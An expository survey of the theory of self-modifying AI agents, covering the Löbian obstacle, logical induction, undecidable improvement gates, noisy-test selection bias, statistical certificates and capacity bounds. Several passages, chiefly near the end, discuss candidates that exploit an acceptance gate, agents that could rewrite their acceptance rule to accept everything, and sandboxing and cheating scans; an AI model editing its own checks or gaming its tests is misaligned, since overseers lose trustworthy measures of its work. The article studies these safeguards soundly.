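Suppose a robot wants to build a successor that opens a door only after proving that the door is safe. To trust the successor without predicting its choice, the robot must prove, for each door, "if the axioms prove that this door is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, if the robot can prove this statement for the door to the stairwell, it can also prove that the door is safe, without any evidence about it. The robot must either withhold its trust or accept a false theorem. The reference page *Tiling Agents* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, calls the failure to establish such trust the "Löbian obstacle".

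The problem extends beyond proofs in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem and become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two replacement logics that avoid this.

Proof-based agents can also go wrong when they reason about their own choices. If an agent can prove that it will open the left door, it can also prove "if I open the right door, I earn nothing", because an implication with a false premise is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists such "spurious proofs" among the pitfalls for logical agents. The Gödel machine's target theorem avoids this problem by comparing the states that result from replacing the switch bit with 1 or 0, whatever value the bit will actually have.

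### Responses to the Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the obstacle in 2013. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recounts, they studied sequences of agents in which each agent must prove that building the next will achieve a fixed goal. One solution is to give each successor weaker axioms, since a strong system can prove that the theorems of a suitably weaker one are true. But the agent then loses some reasoning power with every rewrite, and ten successively weaker systems allow only nine rewrites.

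*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead gives agents a separate notion of when a statement is "assertible". This works most easily if the successor may only think, not act. For a self-modifying machine, that could mean protecting some of its code from rewrites. According to the paper, the problem is much harder when the successor may also act.

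Other researchers replaced proof with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Their result shows that a language can still describe its own probabilities almost perfectly. There is a coherent assignment P of probabilities to sentences such that, whenever a < P(X) < b, P gives probability 1 to the statement "a < P(X) < b".

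The sentence G, defined as "P(G) is less than 1", shows what "almost" means here. If P(G) were less than 1, the principle would give that fact probability 1. But that fact is G itself, so this is a contradiction. P(G) is therefore 1, and G is false. The error is smaller than any positive number, however, because for every number below 1, such as 0.999, P also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) exceeds it. The proof establishes that P exists but gives no way to compute it.

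In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a computable method called logical induction. It updates probabilities for mathematical sentences every day, as if they were prices in a betting market. No trader who uses an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. Several properties follow:

- Each sentence's probability converges. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for sentences the axioms refute.
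- If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the method learns to give the n-th one a probability near 1 by day n, even if its proof is far too long to find by then.
- The method comes to trust its future beliefs. On the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it now gives that sentence a probability of about p or more.

By day n, the method also becomes confident that its axioms produce no contradiction in any proof of up to, say, 2ⁿ lines, though it never becomes certain that they produce none at all. This confidence is a weaker form of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for proofs, and it may be enough for an agent that can tolerate small risks. But the guarantees hold only in the limit, and there is no computable date by which the probabilities will be accurate. A program could use such a date to separate all theorems from all refutable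 sentences, which is impossible. Trust in future beliefs also doesn't establish that a rewrite will earn more reward.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility without needing proofs. In their simplest result, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, using its original beliefs. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because some policy without it produces the same behaviour. They find this unsatisfying, since the agent never has to trust a later version whose choices it can't predict. Their second result lets the agent choose one action at a time, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs already favour coordinated choices. These results, which they present as sketches, explain why an agent might keep its present design but not how to recognise a better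 one.

### Candidates that exploit the test

An agent can decide whether to accept an update by trying to prove that it is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers every possible automatic "gate", a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

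In the basic model, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program scores 0. For any gate, there is a candidate that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate therefore either accepts a candidate that scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1, so no gate can be both sound and complete. A theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

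Searching for an improvement instead of judging every candidate doesn't help. Suppose a searcher reads a list of proposals and must return an improvement whenever the list contains one. The list can consist of one new candidate followed by copies of the present program. The candidate computes what the searcher will return, then fails if the searcher will return it and succeeds otherwise. The searcher therefore either returns a candidate that fails or misses the only improvement.

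A gate that makes random choices also fails. Suppose it always halts and is wrong at most a third of the time on every candidate. A deterministic program could simulate the gate on every possible sequence of random choices, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least one half. This program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

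Either guarantee is easy to achieve alone, since a gate can reject everything or accept everything. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the updates that a proof-checking gate would accept, but no program can list all true improvements, because confirming that the present program scores 0 can require confirming that it never outputs 1. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, a program could list all improvements by adding the missed ones to the list of accepted updates.

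### How much of this is Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. "Better than the present program" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues concede that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. They claim to add three things: an explicit candidate that exploits the gate, the result about searchers, and conditions under which the guarantees hold again.

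The explicit candidate shows how the failure can arise when whoever proposes updates can predict the gate's decisions. The search result goes beyond the usual statement of Rice's theorem, since a searcher needs only one success. But both are worst-case results and do not estimate how often ordinary updates would cause trouble. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) also report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that improvement is undecidable in general, and note that practical systems have replaced proof with statistical approximations.

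The guarantees hold again if the score counts only what a program does within T steps and the gate examines a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit. The gate can then simulate every candidate and return one that scores higher than the current program, if there is one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it times out.

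Noise doesn't always prevent such a calculation. If a known environment has finitely many actions and observations, rational probabilities and rewards, a fixed horizon, and a time limit on each decision, a program can compute expected reward exactly by examining every possible history. This is practical only for short horizons, because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent that doesn't know the probabilities has to estimate expected reward from samples instead.

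### A rising score and a falling one

The bounded gate guarantees improvement only in the score it measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true score. For example, the first version of an agent might solve all ten of its tasks, but slightly too slowly for the time limit. Each update then makes the agent fast enough on one task but unable to solve another.

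| Version | Fast and correct | Slow but correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every measured score is correct, and no candidate tries to deceive the gate. This example is probably more relevant to real systems than the undecidability results, because every real test has a time limit. Retesting the versions with a longer limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend doing this periodically, but do not say how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapt to the retesting schedule.

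### Convergence without a stopping signal

An agent may also reach the right answer without being able to know that it has. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) applies classical results about programs that revise their answers. Suppose an agent must say whether a given program will ever halt. It runs the program, answers "no" until the program halts, and "yes" from then on. Its answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But no computable rule can always determine when the answer has become final, because such a rule would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

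If a computable rule always halts and picks a moment when the current answer is right, an ordinary program can answer the question without endless revision. So a self-improving agent that needs endless revision to reach the right answer can't have a reliable signal that it is finished, even if it can rewrite its own stopping rule.

Knowledge of the problem's structure can supply the missing signal. In one of Lu's examples, a teacher's hidden rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether the total is odd. A learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers even, odd and odd. Both "add the last two digits" and "use only the third digit from the end" still fit. The answer for 6 followed from the other two, so it added no information. Asking about 1 instead would have settled the rule for every number. The learner can recognise this only because it knows the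 rule's form.

Lu also tested stopping criteria on rules of this type with 8, 12 and 16 digits. In one setting, a learner that stopped when its predictions seemed stable exceeded the 2% error target in 193 of 600 trials. A learner given the right inputs to query identified the rule exactly every time, using one query per digit.

### When nearly rational agents modify themselves

An agent that can't verify every rewrite might still choose its rewrites well. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, where each action also specifies the next policy, the ability to self-modify is harmless to a perfectly rational agent if it foresees the effects of its rewrites and judges them by its present utility function. The result also requires that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about percepts depend on the rewrites. Its later policies are then as good as its first, because it would see any loss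 in advance.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak extend this model to imperfect agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Their "ε-optimiser" may choose a plan whose expected discounted value is up to ε below the best available. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, its expected loss of future value at step t, compared with still using its first policy, is at most

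min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1).

A loss of δ at step t reduces the value at the start by γᵗ⁻¹δ, which cannot exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound doubles about every 69 rounds and reaches 1 after about 460. An agent can come close to the bound by earning the maximum reward for 460 rounds, renaming its policy each time, and then switching to a policy that earns nothing forever. This plan reduces the value available at the start by only 1%. If ε is zero, the bound is also zero, so the result for perfectly rational agents follows with probability 1.

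The bound applies to an average over histories, so the loss in a particular history can be much larger. With ε = 0.001, an agent may plan to make itself useless after an observation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and if that observation occurs, the agent's loss is total.

How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care that little about later rewards, they lose only ε, but if they added discounting to make planning easier, the later collapse is a real loss. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* considers the second case more likely.

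The collapse can also happen without self-modification, since a fixed policy that acts well for 460 rounds and badly afterwards has the same value at the start. The comparison assumes that an agent without self-modification stays within ε of the best plan at every later step. An agent that can rewrite itself may discard the planner that would have kept it within ε.

Errors in knowledge do not compound in this way if the agent optimises perfectly. Such an agent may have slightly wrong beliefs, but it won't choose a rewrite it believes is harmful, so the bound on its loss is the same at every date. The loss can still be large. With γ = 0.99 and predictions that can each be off by 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event), the bound is 18% of the maximum value.

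## Testing self-modifications on noisy evidence

An agent that can't prove that a rewrite is beneficial can still test it and compare its score with the current version's. But the scores are noisy, so an agent that tries many rewrites and keeps the highest-scoring one selects partly for luck.

### The best of many scores

Suppose the robot that finds its parcel in 80% of rounds writes 20 new versions of its program, none of which changes its performance. It tests each for 100 rounds. Noise gives each score a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version therefore appears to succeed about 87.5% of the time, a gain of 7.5 points that is due entirely to luck.

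Usually some of the differences between versions are real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best of K measured scores overstates the true one on average:

(1 − h²)σκ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Any error in the incumbent's own score is additional.

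If the true performance of the 20 versions has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise is still 4 points, then σ is 4.5 points and h² is one fifth. The winner's measured score is 8.4 points above the average, but its true performance is only 1.7 points above. If rewrites also make the program 3 points worse on average, as careless edits might, the winner seems 5.4 points better than the incumbent but is actually 1.3 points worse. An agent that repeats this procedure can get worse while recording steady gains.

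Even when an agent tests only one candidate at a time, it can overestimate a change's benefit if it looks only at the candidates it accepts. A rewrite that lowers the true success rate by 4 points beats the current version in such a test 16% of the time, and its apparent gain in those cases averages 2.1 points.

Testing the winner again on fresh rounds removes the selection bias, because the new score was not used to choose it. The new score is still noisy, though, so an agent that makes thousands of such decisions will get some of them wrong.

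### Certificates instead of proofs

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's required proof with a statistical certificate. The agent may use any method to search for rewrites, including noisy screening. After choosing a candidate, it freezes both the candidate and the incumbent and runs them on the same fresh test cases. Each case gives a paired difference X, the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, which lies between −1 and 1. The true gain μ is the expected value of X.

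The k-th test has an error level αₖ, which is the highest probability with which it may accept a candidate whose true gain is zero or negative. The agent fixes the level before the test begins, and the levels for its whole life must satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these levels add up to exactly δ. With δ = 0.05, the first test gets a level of 0.025 and the tenth gets 0.05/110, or about 0.00045.

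Wu and colleagues prove that if the αₖ sum to at most δ, the probability of the agent ever accepting a non-improvement is at most δ. The probability of a false acceptance at test k is at most αₖ, so the probability of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the αₖ. The tests do not have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. Tests that end in rejection also count toward this sum. If the agent changes only through accepted updates, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true score never falls.

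The agent can also check its results during a test without invalidating it. Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it on the candidate before each case. After n cases, the gambler's wealth is

(1 + λX₁)(1 + λX₂)…(1 + λXₙ).

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, this wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The agent can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 2,200 for the tenth test.

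A certificate establishes less than a Gödel machine's target theorem, which compares utility over the rest of the machine's life. A rewrite could pass a statistical test by scoring slightly higher today, even if it deletes the code for writing new versions. Wu and colleagues also distinguish a trained program from the procedure that trained it. Evidence that one trained network beats another doesn't reliably predict what the same procedure would produce next time.

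### How many tests a certificate needs

The simplest test fixes the number of cases n in advance and accepts the candidate if its average gain exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). Wu and colleagues show that this test accepts a candidate with true gain μ with probability at least 1 − β whenever

n > (2/μ²)[√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β)]².

In the tenth test, where α = 0.05/110, a modification with a gain of 0.1 needs about 3,700 paired cases to have a 90% chance of acceptance. A gain of 0.01 needs about 370,000, because the number of cases needed to tell options apart is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between them.

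Lowering a test's error level adds far fewer cases than detecting a smaller gain. The thousandth test has an error level about 9,000 times smaller than the tenth, but it needs only about 6,300 cases to detect a gain of 0.1. If every accepted rewrite instead removes half of the remaining excess error, which starts at 0.2, the gains are 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Each gain needs at least four times as many cases as the last, and the tenth needs almost a billion. By then the agent is within 0.04 percentage points of the irreducible error, so the number of cases needed sets a practical limit on the agent's error slightly above the theoretical one.

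The formula gives enough cases for this particular test, but a better test can need far fewer. Suppose the two versions agree on 97% of cases, the candidate alone is right on 2% and the incumbent alone on 1%, so the gain is 0.01. If the candidate were no better, it would be right in each disagreement with probability at most one half, so the agent can ignore the agreements and treat the disagreements as coin tosses. For the same error level and chance of acceptance, it needs roughly 190 disagreements, which takes between 6,000 and 7,000 cases instead of 370,000. Pairing therefore helps most with small edits, which leave most behaviour unchanged.

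### Experiments with certificates

Wu and colleagues first tested their method on a problem small enough to calculate every true gain. A program estimated 36 integrals by dividing an interval into pieces, and each proposal changed the number of pieces. The score was the share of integrals that the program estimated to within 0.001. They performed 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds of proposals. Every rule except "reject everything" began with a screening test of eight cases.

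| Rule for accepting a proposal | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired cases per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at a constant 5% level | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test from a lifetime budget of 5% | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |

Certification prevented every observed false acceptance and raised the final score by 1.84 points, but used about 8.9 times as many evaluations. The constant 5% level did equally well, so the benefit came from the confirmation tests, and the lifetime budget made no visible difference. When the required precision was 0.0001, screening alone made no false acceptances in any run and reached the same final score as certification, though certification used about three times as many cases.

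Wu and colleagues simulated four settings with noisier gains. In all four, the lifetime budget led to a lower final score and more testing than the constant 5% level. In one setting, where no proposal could gain more than 0.1, the agent accepted an average of 0.32 useful updates per run under the lifetime budget, compared with 1.30 under the constant level, and its final gain was about a quarter as large.

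The budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from between 3.4% and 4.0% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. Even at the constant level, at most one run in 2,000 accepted a harmful change. Counting false acceptances can therefore exaggerate the value of caution when most bad proposals are useless rather than harmful.

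The size of the gambler's stakes was part of the problem. With λ = 0.2 and results of +1 or −1, a true gain of 0.1 makes the logarithm of wealth drift very slightly downwards, so acceptance depends on a lucky run. The tenth test accepted such a gain only 4.6% of the time, but no test with the same error level and limit of 512 results could have accepted it more than 14.6% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier. In each round they trained three branches from the current network at different learning rates, chose the one that did best on a development set, and compared it with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. In the first round, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only its parent was right on 954, and the candidate replaced its parent. The second round's candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development set, but on the fresh draws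 only the candidate was right 401 times and only its parent was right 405 times.

The agent kept its current network, and in a final check on other images the rejected network scored only 0.04 points higher. With about 800 disagreements in 25,000 draws, the test could reliably confirm only gains of several tenths of a point, so a real gain of 0.04 points would almost certainly have failed it.

*PACE* (2026) deliberately tests every change to an agent at the same level α. It found that a variant that controlled errors across rounds was so strict that it sometimes missed the one genuine improvement. But with a constant level, false acceptances can accumulate. If an agent tests 1,000 useless rewrites and wrongly accepts each with probability 5%, it will adopt about 50 of them. Whether that matters depends on how much harm the bad ones do and whether the agent can undo them.

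### Why acceptances can run out

A lifetime budget may eventually stop the agent from accepting anything, including real improvements. Wu and colleagues prove this for tests with bounded evidence. Suppose no result of a test is ever more than C times as likely under the true probabilities as it would be if the candidate made no difference. A test with level αₖ then accepts any candidate, however good, with probability at most Cαₖ. Adding up these probabilities gives

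expected number of acceptances ≤ C(α₁ + α₂ + …) ≤ Cδ.

This number is finite, so with probability 1 the agent accepts only finitely many updates in an unlimited life.

For example, suppose each test consists of 20 results, each +1 or −1, and no candidate's expected gain or loss per result exceeds 0.1. Then C is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, and with δ = 0.05 the expected number of acceptances is at most 0.34. The agent therefore has at least a 66% chance of never changing, even if every rewrite it proposes is an improvement.

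With 512 results per test and no limit on gains, the general bound is 2⁵¹² × 0.05, which has 153 digits. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of when the agent will stop accepting modifications. It still implies that an agent will stop above the irreducible error if reaching it would take infinitely many small improvements.

An agent can escape this result by collecting more evidence for later tests. Longer tests can offset the shrinking error levels because the required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of k when the gain stays the same. That number must grow much faster if the gains also shrink. A single observation can also be decisive. For example, no finite C applies if a candidate once opens a lock that the agent knows its incumbent can never open.

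Another option is to change the error criterion. An agent could limit the expected proportion of its acceptances that are false, instead of the probability of making any false acceptance. Under some rules of this kind, each acceptance restores part of the error budget, so the agent can keep accepting updates indefinitely, but it can also keep making mistakes. Starting a new 5% budget every year has a similar effect, and after 20 years the combined bound on the probability of a false acceptance reaches 100%.

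The result also limits only the number of accepted rewrites. A single accepted rewrite could install a learner whose error converges to the irreducible level, such as the robot's tally of right and wrong readings. The robot would then keep learning without further certificates.

### Rewrites that fix one thing and break another

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, study agents that keep the same language model but rewrite the "harness" around it, meaning its prompts, tools and code. Such an agent usually looks for rewrites that fix its recent failures, and these can damage tasks it already does well. If Z is the incumbent's failure rate, the change in its expected score is exactly

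Z × (average change on failed tasks) + (1 − Z) × (average change on the rest).

The averages weight each task by how often the incumbent fails or succeeds at it. Suppose the incumbent fails 20% of the time, and a rewrite raises the score on failed tasks by 25 points. This adds 5 points to the overall score. If the rewrite also lowers the score on the remaining tasks by 7 points, the overall score loses 5.6 points, for a net loss of 0.6.

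Cai and colleagues therefore set two requirements for an acceptable rewrite. Its contribution from failed tasks must be at least λ, and its average change on the other tasks, in either direction, must be at most δ. The total gain is then at least λ − (1 − Z)δ. (This δ is a tolerance for changed scores, unlike the error budget above.)

A rule that always assumes the worst loss within the tolerance δ will stop accepting rewrites too early. If successes score 1 and failures score 0, an agent with success rate J can gain at most 1 − J by fixing its failures, and the rule subtracts Jδ for possible losses. With δ = 0.05, no rewrite can pass once the success rate reaches 95.2%. Cai and colleagues show that an agent can improve beyond such a ceiling if the rule uses the candidate's measured losses instead, so the ceiling came from the rule and not from a lack of possible improvements.

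They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs needed to recognise an improvement grows without limit as the agent's expected score approaches 1. If the score is u below 1 and the failure rate is fixed at Z, a reliable test needs at least about Z/(10u) runs of the candidate. This lower bound is weak in practice. It is only 20 runs for Z = 0.2 and u = 0.001, and it applies only when outputs labelled as failures still earn partial credit. For the rule based on measured losses, Cai and colleagues show that it is enough for the number of tasks and the number of runs per task to each grow roughly as 1/u², so the total number of runs grows roughly as 1/u⁴.

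An agent may also stop improving because none of the rewrites it proposes are good. If a fraction P of its rewrites would meet both requirements, a pool of N rewrites contains at least one that does with probability 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ. For P = 2% and N = 50, that is 64%, and no method of choosing from the pool can find a good rewrite more often than that. Cai and colleagues construct agents with the same score and the same good rewrites available, but different chances of writing one, so a high score is not evidence that an agent will be good at improving itself.

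An experiment to find out which problem was holding agents back used a model to propose 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming. In repeated runs on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the changes from each of three generation methods appeared to meet the requirements, though these estimates were very uncertain. Only two changes passed validation on 48 tasks.

In validation, one change's estimated contribution from failed tasks was 14.6 points, but it was rejected because the lower confidence limit was 3.8 and the rule required 5. Later runs on the separate tasks supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points. More validation tasks could have solved this problem, but more proposals would not have.

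Certified gains add up over a series of accepted rewrites, but they don't guarantee that the series will continue. Cai and colleagues construct an agent whose first rewrite is certain to improve it but produces a successor that can never improve again.

### Using the same test set repeatedly

Collecting fresh cases takes a lot of resources, so an agent might reuse one validation set to test all its rewrites. It then risks eventually finding a program that fits the set by chance. Wang and colleagues address this by limiting the capacity of the whole family of programs the agent can become.

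Wang and colleagues call a family of predictors learnable if, for any desired accuracy, there is a sample size that works for every distribution of data. With that much data, the learner's error is, with high probability, close to that of the best predictor in the family. For an agent that rewrites itself, the family includes every predictor in every model class the agent can reach under its own rule for accepting changes. Wang and colleagues prove that this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension, a measure of capacity, is finite.

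If the capacity is finite, a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of the errors of all predictors in the family at once, so choosing the one that fits best is safe. If the capacity is infinite, the family can reproduce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. The textbook no-free-lunch argument then shows that, for every sample size, any learner does badly on some target.

The condition applies to the combined family because a limit on each separate class is not enough. Suppose an agent can switch between programs that each contain one fixed labelling. Each program has a capacity of zero, but an agent that switches to whichever labelling matches its data can memorise anything. (An earlier version of the paper stated the condition in terms of the largest single class.)

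The paper's "two-gate" rule keeps the agent within the boundary. Before looking at the validation set, the designer fixes a reference class with a capacity of at most K. The agent accepts a rewrite only if both of these hold:

- The new model class lies entirely within the reference class.
- The new predictor's validation error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.

Here τ is a margin chosen in advance, and ε is large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in the reference class has a validation error within ε of its true error. The measured difference between two predictors' errors is then off by at most 2ε, so every accepted rewrite lowers the true error by at least τ. This holds for any number of rewrites tested on the same validation set, because the bound ε applies to every predictor that could pass the capacity gate.

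The number of accepted rewrites is at most

(R₀ − R*)/τ,

where R₀ is the starting error and R* is the lowest error in the reference class. An agent that starts at 40% in a class whose best predictor errs 20% of the time can accept at most 20 rewrites if τ is 1 point. It may also stop sooner. The rule guarantees that the final predictor is close to the best in its own final class, but there may be much better predictors elsewhere in the reference class.

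ε is of order √{[K + ln(1/δ)]/n} for n validation cases, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. If we take the unknown constant as 1, with K = 100 and δ = 0.05, the agent needs about 16 million cases to be sure of accepting a true gain slightly above 0.01. That is as many as 45 of Wu and colleagues' simplest tests would use at the tenth test's error level, but it pays for an unlimited number of comparisons.

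An earlier version of the paper includes two small experiments. In one, an agent fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 150 training examples with 35% of the labels flipped at random. One policy accepted any increase in degree that didn't raise the training error, and it ended with a test error of 40.9%. The two-gate policy ended at 35.0%, which is about the lowest error achievable, since random flips at that rate make the irreducible error at least 35%.

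However, the experiment provides little evidence about the capacity gate. The cap was 31, and the highest polynomial degree was 30. Polynomials of degree 30 in one variable have a capacity of exactly 31, so if the inputs were single numbers, the cap never rejected anything and the validation margin produced the whole difference.

The other experiment kept the model class fixed and varied the amount of training. A policy that stopped once its total step size reached a set limit had a smaller gap between training and test error than one that continued for 50,000 steps.

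### Letting capacity grow with the data

If an agent's capacity has a fixed cap and the best policy lies outside the capped class, the class term of its excess error never goes away, so the agent can't approach the irreducible error. Consistency in every world therefore requires capacity to grow without limit, which seems to conflict with the boundary theorem.

Suppose the robot's reading is right 90% of the time when the room is brighter than some unknown level and 10% of the time when it is darker. The best policy errs in 10% of rounds. The robot divides the range of brightness into equal bands, and in each band it follows or reverses the reading, depending on which has worked better there. The robot's capacity is the number of bands. If all levels of brightness are equally common, its excess error after m rounds is as follows:

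| Number of bands | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Up to 4 points | Up to 4 points |
| √m | Up to about 0.4 points | Up to about 0.04 points |
| m | About 19 points | About 19 points |

With ten bands, if one contains the level at which the rule should change, the robot will always be wrong in part of that band. With as many bands as rounds, over a third of the bands are empty at any time and many others contain a single reading, so the robot never averages out the noise. With √m bands after m rounds, the bands become narrower while the number of rounds in each still grows.

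An agent can approach the irreducible error if its capacity grows without limit but more slowly than its data. Wang and colleagues suggest raising the cap on capacity in proportion to √m, where m is the sample size. They note that this gives a separate guarantee for each sample size rather than a single guarantee for a class of fixed capacity.

An agent can also let the data choose the capacity. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed this method in 1974 under the name structural risk minimisation. The designer lists model classes of capacity 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the learner picks the predictor that minimises

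(error on the sample) + pen(K), where pen(K) = c√{[K + ln(K(K + 1)/δ)]/m}.

The penalty gives class K an error budget of δ/[K(K + 1)], the same series that Wu and colleagues use for successive tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a suitable constant c, the sample error of every predictor in every class is then within that class's penalty of the true error. Let f be the chosen predictor, from class J, and let g be the best predictor in any other class K. Writing L for true error and L̂ for sample error,

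L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + pen(J) ≤ L̂(g) + pen(K) ≤ L(g) + 2pen(K).

The middle step holds because the learner chose f to minimise the penalised error. For any fixed K, the penalty goes to zero as m grows, so the learner eventually does about as well as the best predictor in each class on the list, or better. If the classes together can approximate any rule, the learner's excess error goes to zero. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger proved in 1996 that such learners can be consistent for every distribution, like the averaging methods in Stone's theorem.

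This is consistent with the boundary theorem, which rules out a single sample size that works for every distribution but does not rule out convergence in each distribution. The finite-acceptance result doesn't apply because the agent uses all the data it has collected for each choice, so the amount of evidence it uses has no fixed limit.

The list of classes has to exist before the data arrive, which looks like a severe restriction for an agent that invents new kinds of model. One solution is to give every possible program a share of the error budget in advance, according to its length. If a fixed programming language has no program that is the beginning of another, a program of ℓ bits can receive a share of δ/2^ℓ, and the shares add up to at most δ. The true error of a predictor with an ℓ-bit program is then at most its sample error plus

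√{[ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]/(2m)},

even if the agent wrote the program after studying the sample. For a 1,000-bit program and δ = 0.05, this allowance is 5.9 points with 100,000 rounds and 0.59 points with ten million. An agent can therefore invent longer programs as its data accumulate, provided that each extra bit reduces the error on its records by enough to pay for itself. Searching for the best such program may still take far more computation than the agent has.

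### A fixed world and a protected test

All these guarantees assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as the situations the agent will face. A rewrite can break this assumption by changing what the agent does. Suppose a new program gains 10 points in lit rooms and loses 10 in dark ones, and 60% of the robot's rounds are in lit rooms. The program passes with a true gain of 2 points on average. If it also leads the robot to spend 60% of its rounds in dark rooms, it will average 2 points less than the old program would on those same rounds.

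If a distribution shift changes no event's probability by more than d, it changes an expected score between 0 and 1 by at most d, so a certified gain of 0.05 remains positive when d is less than 0.05. Cai and colleagues derive a correction for users who change their requests in response to an updated agent. To use it, the agent needs a bound on the shift before it adopts the update, and data from the old distribution may not provide one. Wu and colleagues warn that even if time is divided into periods with separate error budgets, each period still needs test cases that represent it.

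The test pool can also become unrepresentative. In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues drew every test case at random from the same 49,968 images. New random draws keep the test valid for accuracy on that pool, however often the agent is tested. But an agent that gets repeated feedback may learn the quirks of those images and become more accurate on them without becoming more accurate on new ones.

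The other assumption is that the agent cannot alter the test. An agent that can edit its acceptance rule could replace it with one that accepts everything, and later acceptances would then guarantee nothing. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data, the certificate code and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't rewrite. Wang and colleagues allow edits to the gate only if every edit preserves the same limit on capacity.

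*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) takes this approach in a working system. The agent can edit its own harness but not the execution interface or the check that rejects edits outside the harness. Isolated sandboxes and limits on network access make it harder for the agent to get answers directly, and its test runs are scanned for cheating.

Protecting the test for accepting changes restricts self-modification, because the test is part of the agent's program, and it also preserves the test's faults. If the test scores the agent only in lit rooms, the agent can pass thousands of times and still be wrong in every dark room. To correct the test, the agent needs evidence from outside it, such as losses in actual use, and a separate argument that the new test is better than the old one.
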